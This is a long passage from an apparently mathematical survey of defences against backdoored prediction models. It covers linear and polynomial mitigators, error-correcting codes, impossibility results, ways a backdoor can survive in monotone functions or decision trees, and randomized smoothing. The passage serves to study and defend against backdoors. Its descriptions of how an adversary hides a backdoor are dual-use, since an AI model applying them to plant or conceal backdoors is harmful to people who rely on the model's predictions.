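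The failure probability is a bigger problem. The printed bound on it is 4·exp(−ln²(s)/1152), which is informative only once it falls below 1, at about s = 2 × 10¹⁷ samples. Bringing it below one in a million would take about 3 × 10⁵⁷. The true figures are probably higher, because the proof's last averaging step applies a standard inequality as if the batch medians lay in a band of width B, when the width is 2B. Correcting this slip alone raises the first threshold to about 5 × 10³⁴ samples.

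These numbers come from unoptimised constants and do not show how the algorithm would perform. The proof uses only the fact that nearly all batch medians lie within B of the centre. But the difference between two independent draws from the same distribution tends to cluster around zero, and medians of such data usually converge much faster. The mitigator might well be useful with a few thousand samples, but the paper has no experiments to test this.

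The defender could instead fit a new linear function from scratch, which takes on the order of n clean samples. Ordinary least-squares regression does this well under the improved mitigator's assumptions. If X is a ball and the defender has 10n samples, regression predicts h(x\*), even when x\* is on the surface, with a typical error of about a third of the noise in one label, or roughly 0.1δ/n. This is more accurate than Eve's own model, and Eve has no influence on it. The improved mitigator is therefore worth considering only when the defender has far fewer samples. For n = 1,000, √n·ln(n) is about 220 samples, too few for an ordinary regression on 1,000 coordinates. But the printed guarantee is vacuous at that size, and it becomes informative only when the defender has enough samples to fit a linear function with 10¹⁶ coefficients.

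The basic mitigator is easier to justify, since its guarantee holds with realistic numbers and the correction uses no clean samples. The defender still needs some clean samples to check that Eve's model is accurate enough. To be 99% confident that the model misses by more than δ/20n on at most 1% of the population, the defender needs at least 459 samples with no misses. If the input has a few dozen coordinates, those samples would also be enough to fit the linear function directly, with regression that tolerates some outliers. The defender would then have a complete clean model and would not need up to 10,240 queries for every filing.

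The basic mitigator needs fewer clean samples than regression only when n is large compared with the number of samples needed for this check. However, the error it allows in Eve's model is proportional to 1/n. With 100,000 coordinates, the mitigator could replace a regression on hundreds of thousands of labels, but Eve's model would have to be accurate to within a hundredth of a cent on 99% of filings to keep the mitigator's predictions within $200 of the truth.

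## Correcting a single prediction when the truth is a polynomial

If a tax rate rises with income, the tax bill involves income multiplied by itself, so no linear function fits it well, but a polynomial can. Goldwasser and colleagues extend their basic linear mitigator to labels that lie close to a polynomial h of total degree at most d, meaning that each term multiplies at most d variables together, counting repeats. The inputs are again uniform over a bounded convex region X of n-dimensional space, which the defender rescales to fit inside a ball of radius 1.

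Vafa and colleagues note that a polynomial of this kind has roughly n^d coefficients, but its restriction to a line has only about d. The mitigator therefore interpolates along a line, as the finite-field self-corrector does, but chooses its points by correlated sampling.

### Interpolating along a ray

Each round of the mitigator has five steps.

1. Draw a point x₀ uniformly from X and follow the ray from x\* through x₀ to the boundary of X.
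2. Draw d more points x₁, …, x_d on this ray by correlated sampling, so that each of the d + 1 points, taken alone, is uniform over X.
3. Write the distance of each point from x\* as a fraction rⱼ of the ray's length.
4. Query the suspect model f at all the points, and find the polynomial p of degree at most d with p(rⱼ) = f(xⱼ) for every j.
5. Keep p(0) as an estimate of h(x\*).

After s rounds, the mitigator outputs the median estimate.

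Step 4 amounts to solving d + 1 linear equations for the coefficients a₀, …, a_d of p. Each answer gives one equation, a₀ + a₁rⱼ + a₂rⱼ² + … + a_d·rⱼ^d = f(xⱼ). The powers of the distances form a *Vandermonde matrix*, which has an inverse whenever the distances are all different. Multiplying the answers by this inverse gives the coefficients, and only a₀ = p(0) matters. Written out, it is a weighted sum of the answers,

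p(0) = Σ wⱼ · f(xⱼ), where wⱼ = ∏ rₖ/(rₖ − rⱼ), over all k ≠ j.

For d = 1, these are the weights of the linear mitigator.

Take n = 10 and d = 2, and suppose h is 2 + 3r − r² along the ray. Three typical distances are 0.967, 0.920 and 0.833, where the correct answers are about 3.966, 3.914 and 3.805. The weights are about 121.7, −197.0 and 76.3. With unrounded numbers, the weighted sum of the correct answers is exactly 2, the value of h at r = 0. But if each answer is off by 0.01 in the least favourable direction, the estimate is off by 3.95. Errors can therefore grow up to 395-fold here, compared with up to 18-fold in the linear example in the same dimension.

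### Why most rounds succeed

The theorem assumes that Eve's model and h each miss the true label by more than δ₀ on at most a fraction ε of the population, where ε ≤ 1/(20d). The two functions are then within 2δ₀ of each other on all but at most a fraction 2ε of the population. Since each of the d + 1 points is uniform, the chance that the functions differ by more than 2δ₀ at any of them is at most 2(d + 1)ε ≤ 4dε ≤ 1/5. All the model's answers in a round are therefore within 2δ₀ of h with probability at least 4/5.

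If two points nearly coincide, the weights become enormous and good answers are not enough. To bound this risk, we divide the range from 0 to 1 into 20d² intervals, each equally likely to contain a given distance. Two distances land in the same or neighbouring intervals with probability at most 3/(20d²). There are d(d + 1)/2 pairs, so the expected number of close pairs is at most 3/20. So with probability at least 5/6 there are no close pairs, and at least one whole interval lies between any two distances. The distances concentrate near 1, so the last interval is the shortest, but it is still at least 1/(40nd²) long.

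A round avoids both kinds of failure with probability at least 1 − (1/5 + 1/6) = 19/30, or about 63%. In such a round, each weight is a product of d fractions with numerators of at most 1 and denominators of at least 1/(40nd²). The absolute values of all d + 1 weights therefore add up to at most (d + 1)(40nd²)^d ≤ (80nd²)^d. Since each answer is within 2δ₀ of h, the estimate is off by at most 2δ₀(80nd²)^d.

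The printed proof gets the same figure from Gautschi's 1962 bound on inverses of Vandermonde matrices, but it states the bound for a matrix with rows and columns swapped. For example, with distances of 0 and ½, the stated bound is 3, but the norm (the largest row sum of absolute values in the inverse) is 4. The theorem is unaffected because adding up the weights directly avoids this problem.

Unlike the linear mitigator, which discards pairs of points that are too close together, the polynomial version keeps every round and relies on the median. Goldwasser and colleagues bound its failure probability by e^(−s/200), where s is the number of rounds. Getting this bound below one in a million takes 2,764 rounds, or 8,292 queries for d = 2. The bound is loose, and Hoeffding's inequality shows that 389 rounds are enough.

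### Few queries, extreme accuracy

The mitigator makes s(d + 1) queries and uses no clean samples, whereas learning a new polynomial from scratch takes n^Ω(d) samples, that is, a number that grows at least like n to some fixed multiple of d. In return, Eve's model has to be extraordinarily accurate. To keep the answer within δ₁ of h(x\*) at every input, the theorem needs

δ₀ = δ₁ / (4(80nd²)^d).

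The theorem as printed multiplies by (80nd²)^d instead of dividing, which would let a very inaccurate model produce a very accurate answer. This is a misprint, since the algorithm's assumptions use division and the proof requires it.

| Variables n | Degree d | Coefficients to relearn | Queries per round | δ₁/δ₀ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1 | 11 | 2 | 3,200 |
| 10 | 2 | 66 | 3 | 41 million |
| 100 | 2 | 5,151 | 3 | 4.1 billion |
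| 100 | 3 | 176,851 | 4 | 1.5 × 10¹⁵ |
| 100 | 8 | 350 billion | 9 | 1.9 × 10⁴⁶ |

Suppose the tax office wants predictions within $200 of the canonical ones, with 10 variables and degree 2. Eve's model must then be within about five millionths of a dollar of the true bill on 97.5% of filings. Near $10,000, 32-bit floating-point numbers are spaced about a tenth of a cent apart, which is about 200 times this tolerance. The true bills must also be this close to a quadratic polynomial, so the labels can contain almost no noise.

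Much of this is slack in the proof, which allows for every gap between points to be as small as 1/1,600 when n = 10 and d = 2. In the example above, the gaps were 0.047 and 0.087, and errors grew by a factor of 395 instead of 10 million. At degree 1, the theorem is 16 times stricter than the one for the linear mitigator. A more careful analysis would surely lower these numbers.

It could not reduce them to zero, because Eve can exploit the extrapolation here too. In the linear attack on the 10-dimensional ball, an error of at most $1 on 99% of inputs moved the answer at the centre by $4.42. An error that is instead a quadratic function of the distance from x\* can move the answer by $38. Goldwasser and colleagues' improved linear mitigator removes such a bias, but they offer no polynomial version of it.

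With 10 variables and degree 2, the mitigator saves no clean samples compared with relearning the polynomial. It needs at least 182 samples to check with 99% confidence that Eve's model is off by more than δ₀ on at most 2.5% of inputs, and the polynomial has only 66 coefficients. With 100 variables and degree 3, the check takes about 275 samples, while relearning takes at least 176,851. But Eve's errors must then be smaller than the tolerance by a factor of 10¹⁵, which is close to the precision limit of 64-bit arithmetic.

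### Why some loss is unavoidable

Goldwasser and colleagues prove that a loss of accuracy of order n^Ω(d) is unavoidable if the mitigator must recover the true polynomial itself. For even d, they compare two possible truths on the unit ball,

h₀(x) = 0 and h₁(x) = (1 − |x|²)^(d/2).

At the origin, h₀ is 0 and h₁ is 1. But nearly all of the ball's volume is near the surface, where h₁ is almost 0. h₁ is at least n^(−d/4) only where |x|² is at most 1 − 1/√n, and this inner ball contains a fraction (1 − 1/√n)^(n/2) of the volume. For n = 100 and d = 8, the two polynomials differ by less than 10⁻⁴ on all but about 0.5% of the ball.

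If Eve supplies a model that outputs zero everywhere, it is accurate to within 10⁻⁴ on 99.5% of inputs, whichever polynomial is the truth. A mitigator that can only query this model gets zero every time in both cases, so its answer at the origin has the same distribution in both. No answer is less than ½ away from both 0 and 1, so the guaranteed error δ₁ must be at least ½. This is at least 5,000 times the model's error on those 99.5% of inputs.

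A *Chebyshev polynomial* makes the example stronger, because it stays between −1 and 1 on an interval and grows as fast as possible outside it. The Chebyshev polynomial of degree 4 in |x|², scaled to equal 1 at the origin, stays below one millionth on the same 99.5% of the ball. The resulting lower limit of about 500,000 is still far below the 10⁴⁶ in the theorem.

*Remez inequalities* describe the same effect by limiting how large a polynomial can be on a whole region if it is small on most of it. If a polynomial of degree d has absolute value at most 1 on a fraction μ of an interval, its absolute value is at most (4/μ)^d on the whole interval. Arutyunyan (2019), in *Integral Remez inequalities for polynomials on convex bodies*, notes that the corresponding constant for convex bodies tends to infinity as the dimension grows. *Smooth rigidity and Remez-type inequalities* (2020) describes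 the n-dimensional inequality, which also involves Chebyshev polynomials, as sharp. The defender's difficulty therefore comes from polynomials themselves, and choosing query points more cleverly would not remove it.

Goldwasser and colleagues remark, without giving the argument, that the loss remains even if the mitigator has clean samples. One argument is that labels may differ slightly from the true polynomial, so under h₁ they could be zero wherever h₁ is below the tolerance. Samples would then look the same under both truths until one landed in the inner ball. This takes about 200 samples on average for n = 100, but about 9.5 million for n = 1,000.

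The definition of security only requires the mitigator to match a canonical function, which is weaker than recovering the true polynomial. If the labels follow h₁, the zero polynomial also fits them to within 10⁻⁴ on 99.5% of the ball, and the defender may declare it canonical. Answering 0 at the origin is then safe whichever of the two polynomials is true. The argument therefore does not show that every mitigator must lose this much accuracy under the weaker requirement.

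It does show this for the mitigator described here, though. Suppose the true labels are all zero. Eve can supply either h₀ or h₁, since both are accurate enough. Interpolation reproduces any polynomial of degree d exactly, so at the origin the mitigator outputs 0 for one model and 1 for the other. No canonical value is less than ½ away from both. Only a mitigator whose output sometimes differs from that of a model that is exactly a polynomial could do better, and nobody has ruled out such a mitigator.

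### Testing for polynomials over the reals

The closest earlier work is *Low Degree Testing over the Reals* (Arora, Bhattacharyya and colleagues, 2022). Its algorithm tests whether a function on n-dimensional space is close to some polynomial of degree d, and it includes a self-corrector. To correct the value at a point z very near the origin, the self-corrector draws q from a normal distribution and combines the function's values at z + q, z + 2q, …, z + (d + 1)q. Because z is tiny compared with q, the distribution of these points barely depends on z. For points farther out, the self-corrector extrapolates from corrected values near the origin.

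The tester is *distribution-free*, meaning it can measure closeness under an unknown input distribution, as long as it can draw samples and most of the distribution lies within a known distance of the origin. Goldwasser and colleagues need inputs that are uniform over a known convex region, but their mitigator tolerates a model that is arbitrarily wrong on a small part of the population. The approximate version of the 2022 tester guarantees acceptance only for functions that are close to a polynomial at *every* point. This guarantee is useless against backdoors, because if the model met that condition, Eve's answer at x\* would already be nearly right, and a defender could not verify the condition with any reasonable number of samples. Arora and colleagues expect their test to work despite a small fraction of errors, but the errors would have to be rare at the points it queries, which follow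 normal distributions unrelated to the population.

The tester also loses far more accuracy than the mitigator. Its error grows by a factor of 2 to the power (2n)^O(d), compared with (80nd²)^d for the mitigator. The comparison is slightly unfair because the tester has to establish that a nearby polynomial exists, while the mitigator assumes it. Most of the tester's factor comes from a lemma showing that a function close to a polynomial on every line is close to a single polynomial in n variables. The lemma multiplies the error by a number raised to the power n^(40d), and this exponent is 10⁸⁰ for 10 variables and degree 2. Extrapolating outwards from the origin increases the error much less.

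Later work has reduced the number of queries but not this loss. The 2022 tester needs on the order of d⁵ + (d²/ε)·log(1/ε) queries, where ε is the fraction of inputs on which a function must be far from every polynomial to be rejected. *On Optimal Testing of Linearity* removes the logarithm by letting individual corrections fail fairly often, since one successful correction is enough to detect a bad function. *Testing Sparse Functions over the Reals* (Arora, Bhattacharyya and colleagues, 2026) reuses the tester to check whether a polynomial has only a few terms. This check requires each query's answer to be accurate to within 1/2^(2^n), which is about 10⁻³⁰⁸ for 10 variables. The paper also gives a separate test for linear functions with few terms, for which the allowed error shrinks only polynomially in n.

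### Relearning the polynomial from unreliable labels

A defender with plenty of clean samples can fit the polynomial directly, even if some labels are badly wrong. For one variable, *Robust polynomial regression up to the information theoretic limit* (Kane, Karmalkar and Price, 2017) gives a method that divides the interval into short pieces, takes the median label in each, fits a polynomial to these medians, and repeats this on the residuals. If the good labels are accurate to within σ, the fitted polynomial is within slightly more than 2σ of the true one everywhere on the interval.

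*Outlier Robust Multivariate Polynomial Regression* (Arora, Bhattacharyya and colleagues, 2024) extended this to n variables on a cube. Up to nearly half the labels can be arbitrary, and the error at every point is still at most a constant times σ. This does not contradict the lower bound for mitigators, because the paper assumes that bad labels fall on random samples, leaving good labels in every part of the cube, whereas Eve can corrupt the entire neighbourhood of x\*.

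Their method suits problems with few variables. For a polynomial in n variables with degree at most d in each, it needs about d^(2n) uniform samples, up to logarithms and a factor that depends on n. They prove that this growth is unavoidable even when no labels are arbitrary. For d = 2, that is about a million samples for 10 variables and 10⁶⁰ for 100, ignoring the other factors.

For polynomials in many variables, Arora and colleagues point to a 2018 algorithm by Klivans, Kothari and Meka, which tolerates bad labels on inputs an adversary chooses and uses a number of samples polynomial in n^d. It guarantees a small error only on average. A tax office could accept that, because Eve has no influence over a model learned entirely from clean samples and so cannot choose which inputs it gets wrong.

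## What structure the true labels must have

The mitigators described so far work if the true labels are close to a linear function, a polynomial or a Fourier-heavy function, but nobody knows which conditions are necessary. Goldwasser and colleagues have no general description of the population distributions that allow secure mitigation, and Vafa and colleagues listed the question as open in April 2026. Two impossibility results show that a mitigator needs to know something about both the inputs and the labels. A comparison with error-correcting codes shows that some of the theorems' conditions are needed only for the proofs.

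### If the inputs can follow any distribution

Unlike someone who retrains from scratch, a mitigator can query a mostly accurate model. In *On The Power of Membership Queries in Agnostic Learning*, Feldman (2009) proved that queries give no real advantage to an agnostic learner that has to work for every distribution of inputs. In *agnostic learning*, the labels need not follow any function in the chosen class, and the learner only has to do nearly as well as the best function in that class.

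If a learner A uses queries and has this guarantee, someone without query access can simulate A to get within ε of the best possible error.

1. Draw a large sample of labelled inputs.
2. Wherever the same input appears once with each label, delete both copies. Every function is right on exactly one of them, so this doesn't change which function fits best.
3. Treat the remaining sample as the whole population and run A on it with a tolerance of ε/2. If A queries an input in the sample, answer with its label. If A queries any other input, always answer "yes".
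4. Output the function that A returns.

The invented answers in step 3 do no harm, because A has to work even if only the sampled inputs can occur, and every other input then has probability zero. The function it returns therefore fits the sample nearly as well as the best function in the class. If the sample is large enough, the function does about as well on the real population. This takes on the order of (d·log(d/ε) + log(1/δ))/ε² samples, where δ is the probability of failure and d is the *VC dimension*, the size of the largest set of inputs that the functions under consideration can label in every possible way.

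Feldman counts both the functions in the class and those that A might output. The restatement by Goldwasser and colleagues counts only the functions in the class, which is not quite enough, because A may output a function outside the class that fits the sample but fails elsewhere. Their conclusion still holds for efficient learners, because any function that a polynomial-time learner outputs has a short description, so a polynomial number of samples still suffices.

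To apply the theorem to backdoors, Goldwasser and colleagues consider an honest Eve whose model gives the true label everywhere. Mitigating that model amounts to learning with queries. Anyone could therefore turn a mitigator that worked for every input distribution into a learner that doesn't need Eve and takes little extra time. This holds even if the mitigator loses some accuracy, because Feldman's simulation also works for learners with weaker guarantees.

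The argument applies only to global mitigators. A local mitigator queries the model again for each new input, and in the simulation most of those queries would get invented answers. But a local mitigator also needs knowledge of the input distribution, since otherwise it can't determine where Eve's model is likely to be right.

The simulation fails if the learner may assume that inputs are uniform. There are about 10³⁰ strings of 100 bits, so a population of only a million samples is far from uniform, and A's guarantee no longer applies. Feldman showed that if one-way functions exist, then when inputs are uniform, an efficient algorithm can learn a certain class of functions with queries, but no efficient algorithm can predict them noticeably better than chance from random samples.

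In his construction, each input contains two strings z and x, and the label combines a pseudorandom bit computed from z with a parity of x. Random samples almost never repeat z, so their labels look like random bits. A learner that can choose its queries can keep z fixed and vary x. The labels then equal the parity or its negation, and the Goldreich–Levin algorithm can find the parity. The parity encodes the secret keys that generate the pseudorandom bits elsewhere in the input space.

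Feldman spreads the encoding of the keys over nearly the whole input space, because agnostic learning allows arbitrary errors, which could wipe out keys written in one small corner. He does not discuss backdoors, but the same precaution works against Eve. If her model and the true labels both contain few enough errors, a defender can recover every encoded key, wherever the errors are, and use the keys to build a clean model that is right on all but a small part of the inputs. For this class, mitigation is feasible but relearning is not, assuming only that one-way functions exist. Goldwasser and colleagues' own examples, juntas and noisy parities, rely on more specific conjectures. However, Feldman's class is artificial, and real labels are unlikely to have this structure.

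### If the labels have no pattern

Knowing the input distribution is not enough. Goldwasser and colleagues consider uniform n-bit inputs and a truth h drawn at random from all yes-or-no functions, so that the label of one input reveals nothing about any other. Suppose Eve's model labels every input correctly, and a global mitigator uses k clean samples and q queries, each at most a quarter of the number of possible inputs. The mitigator's best strategy is to store the labels it has seen, of which there are at most k + q, and guess the rest. A learner without the model can collect as many labels from samples alone. Some samples will repeat, but T draws from 2ⁿ inputs contain at least T/2 different ones on average when T is at most 2ⁿ, so about 2(k + q) samples are enough to match the mitigator.

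For 20-bit inputs, 1,000 samples and 100,000 queries, the factor of two is larger than necessary, since about 106,000 samples would fill the table. The result compares numbers of labels, not their costs. A tax office that pays an auditor for each clean label and almost nothing for a query might still prefer the queries.

The proof uses only the accuracy requirement, but the security requirement rules out much more. Suppose Eve changes the model's answer at a single input x\*. When h is random, the model's other answers give no evidence of the change. Unless x\* is among the clean samples, the defender can't distinguish this from a case in which Eve is honest and the true label of x\* is the opposite one, so the mitigator answers x\* in the same way in both cases. When the true labels are given by h, security also requires the mitigator to give nearly the same answer at x\* whether or not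 Eve has changed the model. Its answer at x\* is then almost independent of the true label, so the mitigator is right about half the time, however many queries it makes.

The same reasoning applies to structured labels whenever one model is accurate under two different true labelings. If the clean samples don't distinguish the two labelings, a secure mitigator has to behave the same way under both.

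### Four conditions for correcting an answer

The linear and polynomial mitigators avoid this problem, as do the self-correctors they are based on, because the truth at one input depends on its values elsewhere. They all use

- an input distribution that the defender knows and can sample from;
- queries that each, taken alone, follow that distribution;
- a relation that gives h(x\*) from the values of h at the queried points;
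- a limit on how much small errors in those values can change the result.

The condition on queries is stricter than necessary. It is enough that no input is much more likely to be a query than to occur in the population. For example, if each input is at most three times as likely, a model that is wrong on 1% of the population answers at most 3% of such queries incorrectly. The limit on small errors matters only for real-valued labels. Over a finite field, an answer is either right or wrong, so the defender needs only the relation.

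The Fourier method relies on the gap between zero and nonzero coefficients, not on a relation for single inputs. The gap is wide enough that Eve's few errors can't make one kind of coefficient look like the other.

### The truth as a codeword

In both approaches, the possible true labelings differ from each other on too many inputs for Eve's errors to turn one into another. Error-correcting codes use the same idea. A code is a set of strings, called codewords, any two of which differ in many places. A receiver can recover the original from a damaged codeword by finding the closest codeword.

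As in Reed–Muller decoding, the table of true labels is a codeword and Eve's model is a corrupted copy. Eve chooses which entries to corrupt, but the accuracy check limits how many. Suppose any two possible true labelings differ on at least a fraction Δ of inputs. If Eve's model is wrong on less than a fraction Δ/2 of inputs, the true labeling is the only possible one that close to the model, so a defender with unlimited computing power could find it from the model alone.

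Amireddy, Behera and colleagues (2024) note in *Low Degree Local Correction Over the Boolean Cube* that Δ is 2^(−d) for polynomials of degree at most d on n bits. The proof is by induction on the number of bits. Let p be the difference between two such polynomials. Setting its last bit to 0 and then to 1 gives two polynomials in the remaining bits.

- If neither is zero everywhere, each is nonzero on at least a fraction 2^(−d) of its half of the inputs, so p is nonzero on at least that fraction overall.
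- If one is zero everywhere, the other has degree at most d − 1. It is nonzero on at least 2^(−(d−1)) of its half, which is again at least 2^(−d) of all inputs.

The product x₁x₂…x_d is nonzero on exactly this fraction, so the bound can't be improved.

If the labels are noiseless, the model determines the true labels whenever its error rate is below 2^(−d−1). For d = 10, this limit is 4.9 × 10⁻⁴, while the corollary for Fourier-heavy functions allows an error rate of only (τ/12)², or 2.6 × 10⁻⁸, about 18,000 times lower.

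A small change to the algorithm closes this gap for yes-or-no functions of known degree d. Every Fourier coefficient of such a function is a multiple of τ = 2^(1−d), and errors on a fraction ε₀ of inputs change each coefficient by at most 2ε₀. If 2ε₀ < τ/2, or equivalently ε₀ < 2^(−d−1), rounding each of the model's coefficients to the nearest multiple of τ gives the true one. The defender can find the large coefficients with the Goldreich–Levin algorithm, estimate them with further queries to Eve's model, and round them. This recovers the true function exactly and uses clean samples only to check the model's accuracy. The running time is polynomial in n and 2^d unless the error rate is extremely close to the limit. If the labels are also noisy, the sum of the two error rates must be below 2^(−d−1).

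### Correcting functions of bits one value at a time

*Local Correction of Linear Functions over the Boolean Cube* (Amireddy, Behera et al., 2024) gives a method for correcting individual values of a linear function that maps n bits to a real number or to an element of any abelian group. Two different linear functions of this kind disagree on at least half of all inputs. The method tolerates errors on nearly a quarter of inputs, the most that unique correction allows, and uses roughly log n queries.

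Self-correction on a finite group takes two queries, but here the defender can't shift x\* by a random string, because adding bits as ordinary numbers can give 2, which is not a bit. Instead, the method combines several inputs. With bits written as ±1,

(1, 1, 1) = (1, 1, −1) + (1, −1, 1) + (−1, 1, 1),

so if a linear function has no constant term, its value at (1, 1, 1) is the sum of its values at the other three inputs.

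For large n, Eve can corrupt every input in which the numbers of +1s and −1s are far from equal, since such inputs are rare. The defender's queries must therefore be nearly balanced, even to find the value at the all-ones input. The entries of that input add up to n, so no combination of perfectly balanced inputs can produce it. Nearly balanced inputs can, but only with large weights, and q queries never need weights larger than roughly q^q. Bafna, Srinivasan and Sudan used this earlier to show that q must be at least on the order of log n/log log n. Amireddy and colleagues nearly match this bound with about log n inputs, each with entries that add up to 1 or −1.

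Adding up the entries on both sides shows that the absolute values of their weights must total at least n. This is harmless in their setting, where each answer is either exactly right or wrong. If Eve's model could also be slightly off everywhere, the errors could grow by a factor of n or more, much as they do in the linear mitigator for convex regions. The method therefore meets the definition of secure mitigation if labels are exact, such as whole numbers of dollars, with the linear function as the canonical model. Repeating the procedure and taking the most common answer makes the failure probability negligible.

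According to the same paper, no known code over the real numbers combines a growing dimension with a constant number of queries, and earlier work had ruled out two queries. These limits do not apply to the linear mitigator for convex regions, which makes only two queries per round. Unlike a code, which has finitely many positions, a convex region has infinitely many points, so the mitigator can always find two more on a line with x\*. On a computer with finite precision, the points lie only approximately on a line, and the mitigator's large weights magnify the rounding errors.

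In their later paper, Amireddy and colleagues correct polynomials of degree d even when the values are wrong on nearly a 2^(−d−1) fraction of inputs. The number of queries grows roughly like (log n)^d, where n is the number of input bits. For 1,000 bits and degree 2, (log₂ n)² is about 100, while the polynomial has 500,501 coefficients. The query count also includes constants that depend on d and the error rate. The number of queries does not grow with n if the labels belong to a group where adding some fixed number of copies of any element gives zero. Yes-or-no labels have this property under addition modulo 2, because 1 + 1 = 0.

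There is a particularly simple method in this case. Suppose the truth h has degree 2 modulo 2, and draw three random bit strings u, v and w. Adding strings bit by bit modulo 2,

h(x\*) = h(x\* + u) + h(x\* + v) + h(x\* + w) + h(x\* + u + v) + h(x\* + u + w) + h(x\* + v + w) + h(x\* + u + v + w).

The identity holds because adding a polynomial modulo 2 to a shifted copy of itself lowers its degree by at least one, so doing this three times turns any polynomial of degree 2 into zero. Each of the seven queries is uniformly random, whatever x\* is.

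In the earlier tax example, the true label was the majority of three of the 100 answers, and Eve's secret pattern reversed one label in 1,024. Modulo 2, this majority is x₁x₂ + x₁x₃ + x₂x₃, which has degree 2. One round of seven queries gives the wrong answer with probability at most 7/1,024, and the majority of seven rounds is wrong less than once in ten million. The correction would take 49 queries per filing and no clean samples, compared with about 800 samples and tens of millions of queries for the global mitigator. But the tax office would have to keep Eve's model and repeat the procedure for every filing.

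The same seven queries work for x₁x₂ + x₃x₄ + … + x₉₉x₁₀₀ modulo 2. All 2¹⁰⁰ Fourier coefficients of this function have absolute value 2⁻⁵⁰, so a search for large coefficients would find nothing. Secure mitigation is therefore possible without large Fourier coefficients, although one technique requires them.

Clean samples can let a defender tolerate even more errors in Eve's model. When the model is wrong on more than 2^(−d−1) of inputs, several polynomials may be equally close to it. Amireddy and colleagues prove that the number of candidates does not grow with n until the error rate approaches 2^(−d), and show how to compute values of each one. The defender could then use clean samples to pick out the right candidate. For linear functions and noiseless labels, this would work even if Eve's model were wrong on nearly half of all inputs. Even with 1,000 candidates, about 100 samples would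 eliminate every candidate wrong on more than a fifth of inputs, with a one in a million chance of failure. The defender could then recover the true labels by self-correcting any remaining candidate.

### Structures loose enough to hide a backdoor

Some structured functions differ on so few inputs that a backdoored model can have the required structure too. For example, suppose every "yes" on a tax filing is a warning sign, so that changing a "no" to a "yes" never changes the filing's label from fraudulent to honest. Functions with this property are called *monotone*. Jane Lange, Ronitt Rubinfeld and Arsen Vasilyan have studied how to correct a nearly monotone function locally into an exactly monotone one.

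But Eve's model may already be exactly monotone. She can take a fraudulent filing that would count as honest if any one of its warning signs were removed, and relabel it as honest. The model is still monotone, so a corrector that only restores monotonicity need not undo the change.

No mitigator that relies on queries alone can be total variation secure for all monotone truths. Consider a sequence of truths in which the first labels every filing honest and each later one labels another 1% of filings fraudulent, starting with those that have the most warning signs. Every truth in the sequence is monotone, and each is also a model that is 99% accurate for the next. Without clean samples, the mitigator can't determine which of the two is the actual truth, so its output can change only slightly from one to the next. But after about 100 steps every filing is fraudulent, and an accurate mitigator's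 output must have changed completely. Security would therefore have to allow a discrepancy of at least about half a percent, which isn't negligible.

Real-valued linear functions also form a continuous family, but the argument doesn't apply to them under cutoff-loss security, because that definition lets the canonical prediction change slightly at each step.

Limiting a decision tree's depth gives much more protection against backdoors than limiting its number of leaves. A tree of depth d is a polynomial of degree at most d, so the Fourier mitigator and the local correctors both apply to it. But a tree that tests 30 answers one after another can have as few as 31 leaves, one of which may contain only one filing in a billion. Eve could attach such a branch for her secret pattern and still have a small tree. Her branch could then survive *reconstruction*, a method studied by Guy Blanc, Jane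 Lange and Li-Yang Tan that answers queries according to some small tree close to a given function.

### Hard functions

The true labels may also have no relation to one another that a corrector can use. Feigenbaum and Fortnow's theorem suggests that NP-complete problems, such as deciding whether a logical formula can be true, have no such relation, at least when the corrector chooses all its queries in advance. Permanents are at least as hard to compute as these problems but are still easy to correct, so hardness alone does not prevent correction.

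The theorem is only indirect evidence about mitigation. It applies to procedures that recover the exact answer on every input, while a mitigator may aim for a different canonical function and can use clean samples.

### Can the defender check the assumption?

Goldwasser and colleagues suggest that an accurate output can sometimes prove the labels suitable. The rounding method for yes-or-no functions of degree d supports this when the inputs are uniform. Suppose the method outputs a polynomial g of degree at most d that disagrees with the true labels on less than a 2^(−d−1) fraction of inputs. Any other polynomial of that degree differs from g on at least a 2^(−d) fraction, so it disagrees with the labels on more than a 2^(−d−1) fraction. The population distribution alone therefore determines g. Eve can supply a model that makes the method output a polynomial that misses the bound, but not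 a different one that meets it. For d = 3, a defender who accepts g only if it matches all of 215 clean samples has at most a one in a million chance of accepting a polynomial that misses the bound.

For real-valued labels, testing can take fewer samples than learning, but the test may not be precise enough. Suppose the n input coordinates are independent, with mean 0 and variance 1, and the best linear function without a constant term has weights β. For two independent samples (x, y) and (x′, y′), the average of y·y′·(x·x′) is |β|², the part of the labels' variance that this function explains. Because m samples contain m(m − 1)/2 pairs, on the order of √n samples are enough to estimate |β|² roughly, but too few to learn β.

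Kong and Valiant's 2018 work, which Goldwasser and colleagues cite, estimates how much of the labels' variance a linear function can explain. A low estimate can show that the labels are far from linear, but a high one doesn't show that they are close enough to linear for the basic linear mitigator. For n = 100, the mitigator requires a linear function within δ/2,000 of 99% of the labels, where δ is the error the defender will accept. A function that explains 99% of the variance still misses by about a tenth of the labels' standard deviation.

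Checking that inputs are uniform is harder still. Until some input appears twice, a uniform distribution over all n-bit strings looks the same as one over a random half of them. With 100 bits, the first repeat takes about 10¹⁵ samples. *Testable learning*, which Rubinfeld and Vasilyan developed in 2023, avoids having to check uniformity by testing only the properties of the inputs that a learner needs for its accuracy guarantee. But that guarantee covers average accuracy, and a mitigator needs more. If real inputs came from only half of the strings, Eve could corrupt the model on the other half without making it any less accurate on the population, and each uniformly random query would have an even chance of getting a corrupted answer.

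## How smoothing and run-time detection differ

The mitigators work only if the true labels follow a rule that connects distant inputs, and for most real tasks nobody knows such a rule. Two other defences don't need one. *Randomized smoothing* replaces the model's answer at an input with a vote among its answers on slightly altered copies of that input. *Run-time detection* keeps the model's answers but tries to flag each input that triggers a backdoor. Neither defence is safe if Eve can choose which filing to target.

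### A vote among noisy copies

To smooth a classifier f at an input x\*, the defender adds random noise to every coordinate of x\*, queries f at the result, repeats this many times and returns the most common label. The noise in each coordinate comes from a normal distribution with mean zero and standard deviation σ. Suppose f gives the winning label with probability p > ½ under this noise. Jeremy Cohen, Elan Rosenfeld and Zico Kolter showed in 2019 that the smoothed label is then the same at every input within a distance of

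σ · Φ⁻¹(p)

from x\*, where Φ⁻¹(p) is the value that a standard normal variable stays below with probability p. For σ = 0.5 and p = 0.99, this *certified radius* is 0.5 × 2.33, or about 1.16.

The formula comes from the worst-case f. If someone moves x\* in a given direction, the winning label loses the most support when f assigns it to every point on one side of a plane perpendicular to that direction. The plane must lie σΦ⁻¹(p) away from x\*, since noise added to x\* crosses it with probability 1 − p. The label keeps its majority until the moved point reaches the plane.

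In practice the defender has to estimate p. If 1,000 noisy copies all get the same label, p is at least 0.993 with 99.9% confidence, and the radius for σ = 0.5 is 1.23. If 100,000 copies all get the same label, the radius increases only to about 1.9.

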